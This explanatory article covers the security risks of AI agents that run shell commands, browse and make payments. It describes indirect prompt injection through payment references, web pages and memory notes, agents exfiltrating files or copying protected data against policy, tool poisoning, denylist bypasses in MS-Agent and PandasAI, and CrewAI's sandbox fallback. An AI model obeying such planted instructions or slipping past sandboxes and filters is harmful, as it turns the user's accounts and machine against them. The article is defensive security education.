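# Security risks of letting AI agents run commands and use bank accounts

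## How a language model's text becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The tools carry out actions based on the text the model generates, then return the results to it as more text. Agents can edit files, run programs, book travel, send email and pay for goods. Programmers were the first to adopt them, and large technology companies began offering them to the general public during 2026. The ability to act makes agents useful but also creates their security risks, because a wrong sentence can delete a folder or send money to a stranger, rather than just misinform a reader as it would in an ordinary chatbot.

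A language model only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of words) and generates more tokens, which software turns back into readable text. Without tools, a model can only suggest a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In an agent, a program carries out the steps instead. An agent can therefore cause harm on a computer or in a bank account only if the model produces text that describes a harmful action and a program carries it out. A defence can target either the text or the program.

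### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a budgeting assistant to summarise this week's payments. The assistant has one tool, `list_transactions`, which fetches account records between two dates and cannot move money. iAfrica reported on a similar product, a preview that lets ChatGPT subscribers in the United States link accounts at any of more than 12,000 financial institutions and ask about their spending.

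The loop begins when software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once.) Here the window contains the developer's rules for the assistant, the user's request, and a description of the tool. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the arguments it accepts, which are a start date and an end date.

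The model then generates a tool call. This is still text, but in a format that a program can read:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "list_transactions",
  "arguments": {"from": "2026-11-30", "to": "2026-12-04"},
  "call_id": "call_01"
}
```

Nothing has happened to the account yet. The surrounding software has to parse the record, find the matching function and run it with those two dates. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* states that the developer's application does this, not the model. Because the call passes through ordinary code before it takes effect, that code can also refuse it, change it or hold it until a person approves.

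OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls fit the declared format, so a required date, for example, cannot be missing. But a well-formed call can still be the wrong one. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "syntactic validity", meaning that a call conforms to the tool's interface, from "semantic authorization", meaning that the task and its purpose permit the operation and the information in it. Software can test syntactic validity mechanically, but testing semantic authorization requires some record of what the user wanted.

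In the example the call is fine, the program runs it, and the bank's data comes back with the same identifier attached:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": [
    {"date": "2026-12-01", "name": "Northside Grocers",
     "amount": -54.20, "reference": "Card purchase"},
    {"date": "2026-12-03", "name": "J. Marsh",
     "amount": 30.00, "reference": "Thanks for dinner!"}
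  ]
}
```

The software adds this result to the context window and sends the entire text to the model again. The text now contains the information needed to answer, so the model ends the loop by generating a message to the user instead of another call. The message lists one grocery purchase of 54.20 and 30.00 received from J. Marsh.

Longer tasks follow the same pattern with more passes. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Codex builds each new prompt by adding the latest call and its result to the end of the previous prompt. Something the agent read on its third step is therefore still in the prompt on its thirtieth, and can affect what it does then. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items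 that represents the conversation so far.

### Who wrote the text in the window

By the second pass, even this small task has put text by six different authors in front of the model.

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Rules for the budgeting assistant | The application's developer |
| Description of `list_transactions` | The developer, or an outside supplier of the tool |
| Request for a summary of payments | The user |
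| The tool call | The model |
| Dates and amounts | The bank's software |
| "Northside Grocers" | The shop |
| "Thanks for dinner!" | J. Marsh |

The shop's name and J. Marsh's note are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer may have written. Both are harmless here, but J. Marsh, who has no access to the user's account, has added three words to the text that determines what the assistant does next. He could have typed anything the bank's reference field accepts, including an attempt at prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise.

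Developers label the parts of the window. In the interface that Codex uses, each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. The roles don't reliably show who wrote the text. Codex writes a note about the current folder and the type of shell on the machine, and submits it under the "user" role, although the user typed none of it. In Bolin's example of a tool result, the agent reads a project's README file and the result includes the file's contents unchanged, so the window now contains text by whoever wrote that file, perhaps years earlier.

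### Kinds of tools

The damage a bad tool call can do depends mostly on the tool. For example, `list_transactions` takes two dates and returns records, so the worst a bad call can do on its own is return records for the wrong dates.

A shell tool is much broader. A shell is a program that interprets typed text as operating-system commands. The Codex version of the tool requires only the command to run, with optional settings such as a working folder and a time limit. The agent can use it to run any program on the machine that the user's account may run, including those that delete files, install software or send data over the network. Shells also give certain characters special meaning, which makes possible command injection, a flaw in which software treats data as part of a command.

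A code interpreter runs whole programs that the model writes, typically to analyse data or draw a chart. Developers often place it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the program can reach. A file editor can also change what software does, because some of the text it edits is program code or configuration that takes effect when other software loads it. This may happen hours after the edit, and the person who approved the edit may have seen nothing alarming in it.

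A browser tool lets the agent open pages, click and fill in forms. It needs no special arrangement with the website, and if the user is logged in, the agent can do most of what the user could do there by hand. It also exposes the agent to the most text written by strangers, because nearly every page it opens is untrusted content. Payment interfaces are narrower but have more direct consequences, because a call that specifies a purchase or a recipient and an amount moves money.

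The risk also depends on where a tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run inside the developer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The shell and the file editor are client tools. Anthropic publishes their format and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful examples in that format, but the developer's code executes the commands. A destructive command sent to a client tool therefore affects the developer's or the user's machine, unless someone has put a sandbox in between.

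Developers can restrict a tool by letting the model choose fewer of its arguments. OpenAI's guide says that if the application already knows which order a customer is asking about, the refund tool should take no arguments, and ordinary code should supply the order number. The guide recommends this for reliability, but it also helps security, because text in the context window can't steer the refund to a different order. Developers can't restrict a general-purpose shell this way, because its purpose is to run whatever command the model writes.

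### The Model Context Protocol

An agent that works with a calendar, a code repository and a bank needs a connection to each. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to make these connections, so that a supplier can write one connection that works with many agents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding agent. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that handles the exchange with a server, and one host can run many clients. If the budgeting assistant used MCP, `list_transactions` would run on a server maintained by the bank or a data company, and the host would forward the model's call there.

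In the July 2026 version of the protocol, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. Like the record above, a sample request in the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies the operation, `tools/call`, and the tool, in that case a search.

Adding an MCP server is convenient, but it requires trusting a third party. The server's descriptions of its tools go into the context window, so the third party can write text that the model reads before any tool has run. With OpenAI's models, those descriptions become part of the system message, which has the highest priority. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. The protections around an agent's built-in tools may not extend to the added ones. For example, the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and Bolin states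 that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A user who has read that Codex runs commands in a sandbox could easily miss this limitation.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent normally acts with its user's permissions. A shell command runs under the user's account, a browser click uses the user's login, and a payment charges the user's card. The operating system, website and bank check whether the user is allowed to take the action, but they usually can't check whether the user asked for it.

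This gives outsiders a reason to target the agent. J. Marsh cannot log in to the account in the example, but the agent that reads his words can. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) had permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had no bug in the ordinary sense, but it used its own permission for a request that should have depended on the user's.

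The compiler received the file name from one identifiable person, so a better design could have checked that person's rights. But an agent's context window contains both the request and the outsider's text, and both influence the single call that the model generates. The resulting record has a tool name and arguments, but no field for who prompted it.

What an outsider can gain depends on which tools the agent can use together. An agent that can only read transactions could give its user a misleading summary. If it can also send email, it could pass the user's financial records to someone else, and if it can make payments, it could move the money. Methods of giving agents account access differ considerably in how far they allow this.

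Tool permissions control whether an agent may use a tool, not what it may put into the call. Dong and colleagues tested what models put into calls, using invented customer profiles. A model had to prepare a product offer under a written policy that restricted the use of the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, while a planted memo, such as a launch checklist or an audit note, presented those details as required. In 40 of the 90 sessions with a restrictive policy, the model copied protected details into the call anyway. Under the strictest wording, it did so in 8 of 30 sessions, all 8 with Claude models and none with DeepSeek's. With six sessions per model at each policy level, the study is too small to rank the models, and the researchers only recorded the proposed calls without sending them. The results do show that a model may not follow a rule in its context window when other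 text there contradicts it, whereas a check in the surrounding software would have stopped all 40 calls.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Until recently, most people who gave an agent this kind of authority were software developers, who had some idea of what a shell command could do. Then, on September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, fill out forms, send email and book travel. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October 21, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta gave these figures itself on an earnings call,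 but even on a sceptical reading, many people have let an agent spend money for them.

OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, appeared in September for subscribers on a $100-a-month plan. On December 2 the company opened it to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each dot has its own computer and works across whichever apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can choose from more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). They do not always wait for a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund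 request once the user approves.

Both companies keep the user involved at certain points. Meta (2026) promised in its launch announcement that Muse would check with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that people could set limits such as letting it read their email but not send any. Muse also uses stored passwords without being able to see them, which protects the passwords from theft but does not stop Muse from misusing the accounts they open.

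## Why agents obey instructions hidden in what they read

If J. Marsh had used the payment reference to type an order to the budgeting assistant instead of a thank-you note, the assistant might have obeyed it. The payment reference and the user's request reach the model in the same form, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat the reference as bank data rather than as an instruction.

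### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the context window, software joins its parts into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the developer's rules, the user's request and each tool result begin and end. These tokens carry the role labels that Bolin describes for Codex.

Ordinary software can apply a label like this as a strict rule and never run anything marked as data. In a language model, the markers are tokens like any others, and they affect the output by changing the probabilities of what comes next. Training makes a model likely to follow text marked as the user's and to treat a tool result as information, but it does not guarantee either. Written rules have the same weakness, as the experiment by Dong and colleagues showed.

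Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels count inside four openly available models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels, including "user" and "tool". They then trained a simple classifier to identify a token's label from the numbers the model computes as it processes that token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, and found that the way a message was written had more effect than its label. The classifier still gave the messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, depending on the model, and at most 20% of being tool output.

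A planted instruction typically reads like a user's request but sits inside a tool result. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. This is good evidence that agents obey planted instructions because they register them as user text, though the models tested had only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The same method suggests why long system prompts lose their force. Tokens registered less as system text the later they came in the sequence, and adding system labels made no difference.

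### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An indirect prompt injection arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a payment reference. The victim is usually the user, who may only have asked for a summary. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and wants to override the developer's instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone misusing a translation service.

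In jailbreaking, a user also tries to get round rules, but ones that the model's maker trained into it, such as a ban on writing phishing emails. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has objected to people using it to mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters because a developer who thinks prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing may leave the problem to the model's maker.

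Usage of the term "prompt injection" still varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for attacks by a third party, which excludes direct injection by the user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps in one attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the context window, and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to act on it. But an attacker often doesn't need the second step, because the agent may not refuse a planted request for something it does every day, such as sending an email.

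Indirect injection is the bigger worry for people who use agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, and one page with hidden instructions can affect every agent that reads it.

### From a translation trick to working agents

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that companies were already building products by pasting customers' text into prompts like Goodside's. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any post about remote work, and users soon made it write whatever they liked.

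All these attackers typed their instructions to the model themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could instead place instructions in material that an application would later retrieve. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the page open in a user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see. The paper also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications built for the study with GPT-4. It compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. It also predicted that email assistants would pass injections on to other people and that injections would survive in an application's memory.

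The same weakness has since become more dangerous because the applications can do more. Brodt and colleagues collected 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 involved chatbots that searched the web or interpreted images. Seven of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 involved coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords and keys.

Early prompt injections mostly told the model to ignore its previous instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, which means deceiving people with a plausible story. The memos that Dong and colleagues planted were attacks of this kind. A filter that searches for known malicious phrases does little to stop them.

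Defences have improved too. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default in its programming agent, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Willison (2026) quoted the company's report that, in a test it had commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models, and he asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month he wrote about *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got past the check.

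### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for querying databases. A badly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. A visitor who knows which punctuation ends the username can add another command after it, and the database will run that too.

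The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately:

```python
cursor.execute("select * from users where username = ?", [username])
```

The database now treats the username as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. No input can turn it into a command.

In 2022 Willison hoped that model makers would offer something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. Four days after naming the problem, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build into language models as they were then designed.

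*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the problem by comparing language models with databases. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can tell it which is which and it will keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It doesn't process instructions and data separately, so a programmer can't make it treat a piece of text only as data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data in the prompt, but the model still processes both in the same way.

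David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem described above. A programmer could have repaired the compiler that overwrote the billing records, but a model stays confusable, so its developers have to limit the damage when someone confuses it. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when most websites depended on SQL and few were protected against SQL injection.

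Brodt and colleagues also note that prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to use, while SQL injection mostly affects the database. They add that a prompt injection can fail on one run and succeed on the next, unlike SQL injection, which has the same effect every time. A developer who tries an attack once and sees it fail therefore has little evidence that the application is safe from it.

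Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a mathematical rotation to the embeddings of all tokens that the application marks as data, so the same word is represented by different numbers in a web page than in an instruction. An attacker who controls only the wording of a page can't undo the rotation. But the model still has to learn from examples how to respond to rotated tokens, so the separation isn't enforced by a rule as it is in the database.

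### Training models to rank instructions

The NCSC's David C argues that protection can't be guaranteed, but he also lists measures that lower the risk. Model makers have relied heavily on training models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the developer's message should outrank the user's, and that both should outrank anything a tool returns.

A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. The model learned to follow all the instructions when they were compatible and, when they conflicted, to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a web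 page was illegitimate.

An agent rarely needs to follow instructions in a page it is summarising, but much of its other work requires following instructions it reads. A programmer who asks an agent to install a project wants it to follow the installation steps in the README file, which a stranger may have written. The agent has to distinguish the steps that serve the user's purpose from any that don't, and knowing where the text came from isn't enough to tell them apart.

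Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a precise form. OpenAI had by then added a separate level for developers, so the order runs system, developer, user, tool. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy role i. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
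- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

The model obeys each role unless that would mean disobeying a higher one. If the user asks for a summary of a page, and the page contains an instruction to send an email, this rule, read literally, permits the email because the agent can do both. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by also treating instructions unrelated to the task as illegitimate.

To train GPT-5-Mini on the ranking, Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages designed to make it break a higher-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. A short program checked each response, and the model earned a reward for obeying the higher-ranked instruction. Its average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the untrained model and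 11.7% against the trained one. Only about 0.4% of attempts worked against the trained model, but people made an average of 52 attempts per task. Most of the tasks were simple text exercises, not the work of an agent with a shell or a bank account. After the training, the model won slightly fewer comparisons with an older OpenAI model on ordinary questions.

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from such training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on recognising familiar attacks, so a new phrasing can defeat them. They argue that a model that recognised where text comes from should resist even attacks it has never seen. Guo and colleagues found that their model's improvement carried over to kinds of attack missing from its training, so it had not simply memorised a list, but determined people could still find wordings that worked. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies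 at Inference Time* (2026) reports a similar weakness, in which a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, which called the comparison misleading, the company was still optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly could greatly reduce the danger. Although their tones differ, OpenAI and the NCSC both expect the risk to shrink but not disappear. How much the remaining risk matters depends on how often an attacker can try and what one success is worth. For example, someone who can send a million emails can still do harm with a very low success rate.

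System design can help even when the model obeys a hidden instruction. David C recommends that, while an agent processes someone's text, it have no more privileges than its developer would give that person. Ordinary code can enforce this limit however persuasive the text is, and later sections examine designs that do so.

### The lethal trifecta

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Many email assistants meet all three, because the inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. The third condition is the easiest to overlook. A web request can carry data in its address, so an agent whose only internet access is loading images may still be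 able to leak a password.

A user can assemble the trifecta without noticing. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and each may look safe alone. Sometimes a single server provides all three parts. Willison describes one for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read problem reports filed by anyone, read the user's private code, and expose that code by proposing changes.

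He argues that the only reliable remedy is to remove one of the three conditions, and that blocking the agent's means of sending data out is usually the least disruptive option. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to ChatGPT users in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still affect what ChatGPT tells the user.

The trifecta describes only data theft, so an agent that avoids the trifecta can still do serious harm. A shell command can delete a folder without any private data leaving the machine, and a payment tool can send money to a stranger who learns nothing else about the victim. Brodt and colleagues list financial loss and remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run code on someone else's machine, separately from data theft. David C's test is more useful for agents with such tools, because it has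 developers assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### Injections that persist

Many injections work only once, because the planted text disappears with the rest of the context window when the conversation ends. But Brodt and colleagues argue that injection has developed into something closer to malware, which they call "promptware", and that some of it can survive from one session to the next. They divide an attack into seven stages: injection, jailbreaking, exploring what the agent can reach, storing the planted instructions for later, fetching new orders from the attacker, spreading the instructions to other systems, and the harmful action itself. Attackers can skip most of these stages.

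The weaker form of persistence relies on content that stays where the attacker put it. An instruction in an old email or calendar entry does nothing until the user asks a related question and the application retrieves that item, perhaps weeks later. The stronger form uses long-term memory, the notes that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini keep about a user and add to later conversations. If an injection makes the agent save a note, the application will put the attacker's words into every later context window, even if the user never returns to the original page. Researchers demonstrated this with ChatGPT in September 2024. In another demonstration the following month, the saved note made ChatGPT keep checking the internet for new instructions, so the attacker could change its orders at any time.

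It is hard to say how common such elaborate attacks are. At least 21 of the 36 cases passed through four or more stages according to the paper's abstract, but at least fifteen according to its introduction. The cases were chosen for their prominence, and many are demonstrations by researchers, so they show that complex attacks have become possible but not how often criminals use them.

An attacker's instructions can also persist in a tool's description, because the agent's software supplies the description to the model at every step. In tool poisoning, a kind of indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to influence which tools the agent uses by putting instructions in a tool's description or in the content the tool returns.

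Simple versions of this attack tend to weaken as a task goes on. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a poisoned description that told the agent to call a malicious tool when a certain pattern appeared, and made the pattern appear at different points in a 20-step task. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in the early steps but soon almost never did. The researchers found that as the text grew longer, the models became less likely to mention the pattern in their reasoning, and so less likely to act on it. This weakening offers little protection, because the researchers then built a more sophisticated version that kept working in longer tasks.

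## How generated text reaches the command line

Coding agents act mostly through a shell. Suppose a user asks one to get a downloaded project working, and the setup instructions in the project's README file include running a script. The model puts the script's name in a call to its shell tool. The shell splits this text into words, replaces any variables with their values and has the operating system start the script with the user's permissions. The script can then read the user's files, including any that hold passwords or keys, connect to the internet and start other programs. These steps are the same whether the script is useful or harmful.

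Coding agents need to run commands because they have to run code to find out whether it works, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the chipmaker NVIDIA's red team published in January 2026. (A red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses.) The agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor or control what the resulting program does.

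Text can become a harmful running program by three routes:

- The model chooses a harmful command, either because planted text persuaded it or because it made a mistake.
- The command looks safe, but a piece of data inside it contains characters that the shell treats as code.
- The agent writes a file that other software runs later.

A defence that closes one route may leave the other two open.

### Data that the shell treats as code

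Some characters have a special meaning in a shell, such as the semicolon, which ends one command and begins another. The University of Bamberg's *CWE-78* reproduces the definition by the US nonprofit MITRE, under which command injection becomes possible when a program builds a command from someone else's data without neutralising such characters.

In this Python example, a program wants to display a file with `cat`, a command that prints a file's contents. The file has an odd name, but Linux allows it:

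```python
import subprocess

name = "notes.txt; echo HELLO"

subprocess.run("cat " + name, shell=True)   # one string, read by a shell
subprocess.run(["cat", name])               # separate arguments, no shell
```

The first call joins the command and the file's name into one string and passes it to a shell, which parses it as two commands. The shell tries to display a file called `notes.txt`, then runs `echo HELLO`, which prints HELLO. The programmer didn't write the second command. It came from the file's name, and whoever chose the name could have put a different command there.

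The second call gives the operating system a program and one argument. No shell reads the file name, so `cat` looks for a file whose name includes the semicolon. Batchelder, in *Shell = Maybe*, calls the single string the more familiar way to run a program, which helps explain why the mistake is so common. According to Python's documentation, quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019) on the language's bug tracker, the programmer is responsible for putting quotation marks in the right places whenever a shell is involved.

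Separate arguments do for commands roughly what parameterised queries do for databases. They settle where the data begins and ends, but they have no bearing on whether anyone should run the command in the first place:

```python
subprocess.run(["rm", "notes.txt"])
```

This deletes `notes.txt`. Passing the argument correctly doesn't protect the file if a planted sentence led the model to request the deletion. Keeping arguments separate also doesn't control how the receiving program interprets them. Many programs treat a value that starts with a hyphen as a setting, and a shell will interpret its argument as commands.

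Passing arguments separately helps most in narrow tools, such as one that always runs `cat` and lets the model supply only the filename. With a general shell tool, the model combines the command and its arguments into one string, so it has to add the right quotation marks around an odd filename, and it may omit them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) advises developers to clean up filenames, document titles and other outside data before they reach a command line.

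OpenAI's Codex had an ordinary command injection flaw. According to ClawdBytes (2026), researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex used an access token to copy projects from GitHub and passed the name of the requested branch (a parallel version of a project) into a setup script without checking it. A specially written branch name could make the script send the token to an attacker. The researchers also found a way to make that name look normal in Codex's web interface. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by February 5, 2026. Better training of the model wouldn't have helped, because the setup script handled the name unsafely whatever the model did.

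### Why denylists fail

Some developers who give an agent a general shell try to screen its commands with a denylist. The shell tool in MS-Agent, an open-source agent framework from the ModelScope project, passed each command to a function called `check_safe()`, which was supposed to block dangerous commands by checking the text against a list of forbidden patterns.

The security researcher Itamar Yochpaz found ways past the denylist. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), note VU#431821, describes the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2026-2256. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps people who find software flaws work with the vendors who must fix them.) An attacker needed only to get the agent to read some text, for instance in a document that the user had asked it to summarise. If that text led the model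 to write a command the denylist didn't block, the shell ran it with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process.

The tool put commands through six layers of validation, but Yochpaz still found several kinds of gap, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*. The denylist allowed some interpreters, programs that run other programs' code, so an attacker could put the harmful part in that code and leave the command looking normal. It also allowed some network utilities that can send data out. The tool checked each command against the denylist as written, but the shell interprets a command before running it. Shells accept many ways of writing the same thing, through encodings, variables and alternative syntax, so a pattern that catches one version can miss another. Whoever writes a denylist has to anticipate every version, because an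 attacker needs only one that was missed.

Vulnerability databases classify this as command injection. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026), for example, lists it under CWE-77, MITRE's broad class for such flaws. But it differs from the `cat` example because an attacker could influence the model to write the whole command. Passing arguments separately would have blocked the tricks with shell syntax, but it would not have stopped the model from running harmful code through a permitted interpreter.

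Yochpaz found the flaw in version 1.5.2. *PYSEC-2026-2668* (2026), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, lists every release through 1.6.0rc1, a test version of 1.6.0, as affected. Snyk, a security company, recommends upgrading to 1.6.0 or later. CERT/CC contacted ModelScope on January 15, 2026, and had received neither a statement nor a patch when it published its note on March 2. Neither OSV nor Snyk describes what changed in 1.6.0, so its filter may still be unsound. For any version, CERT/CC's advice is to give the agent only trusted content, run it in a sandbox or with few permissions, and replace the denylist with a strict allowlist.

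Filters on program code have the same weakness. The PandasAI library answers questions about data by turning them into Python code and running it. It screened the code for dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's red team bypassed the screening by calling functions in unapproved libraries that the approved ones had loaded. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, an outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. On November 20 they confirmed that the fix addressed NVIDIA's original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that bypassed it.

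The maintainers eventually added two defenses: a second language model that checks the code, and an extension that runs the code in a sandbox. NVIDIA thinks attackers can also get past the second model. Its red team argues that only the sandbox is a dependable boundary, because it limits the damage even if a filter misses the harmful code.

### When the sandbox is missing

A sandbox protects the machine only when code runs inside it. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a tool that ran Python code in a container made with Docker, a widely used program for isolating software. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a weaker environment called SandboxPython.

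This weaker environment also relied on a denylist, which blocked certain Python modules but not `ctypes`. Code could use `ctypes` to escape because it lets Python call C functions. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported this and three related flaws. CERT/CC published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (VU#221883) on March 30, 2026.

| Flaw | What went wrong | CrewAI's eventual fix |
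|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | Code could escape from the fallback environment | Removed the code tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The framework did not properly check that Docker was still running, and fell back to the weaker environment | Removed the code tool |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools fetched web addresses without checking them, including addresses inside a company's network or cloud service | Added a check on addresses |
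| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool for loading data files would read any file on the server | Added a check on file paths |

An attacker who used direct or indirect prompt injection to influence an agent that had the code tool could combine these flaws. Reading files and internal addresses could expose passwords and keys, and running code could give the attacker control of the machine. A CrewAI agent had the code tool only if a developer added it or turned on a setting called `allow_code_execution`.

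CrewAI at first defended part of the design, pointing out that the tool checked for Docker at the start of each run and that its documentation described the fallback. But it conceded that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout and not notice when it was gone. Engineers say a system "fails open" if it keeps running without a protection that has stopped working. If the tool had failed closed, it would have refused to run any code until Docker came back. CrewAI said it was considering that as an option and would meanwhile add `ctypes` and related modules to the denylist.

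In a later statement, dated May 20, 2026, the company said it had removed the code tool entirely and that current releases fixed all four flaws. It now directs developers to sandboxes from other suppliers. Developers can still switch off the new checks on paths and addresses with a setting. CERT/CC's note includes the company's statement but also keeps an older passage saying that no complete patch exists, so someone who reads only the first half will wrongly conclude that the flaws are still not fully patched.

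Severity scores are a poor guide to such flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates CrewAI's Docker fallback 9.8 out of 10, or critical. OSV rates the MS-Agent flaw 6.5, or medium, partly because it rates the impact on the secrecy and integrity of data as low. That low impact rating is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's description, in which an attacker can run any command the MS-Agent process may run.

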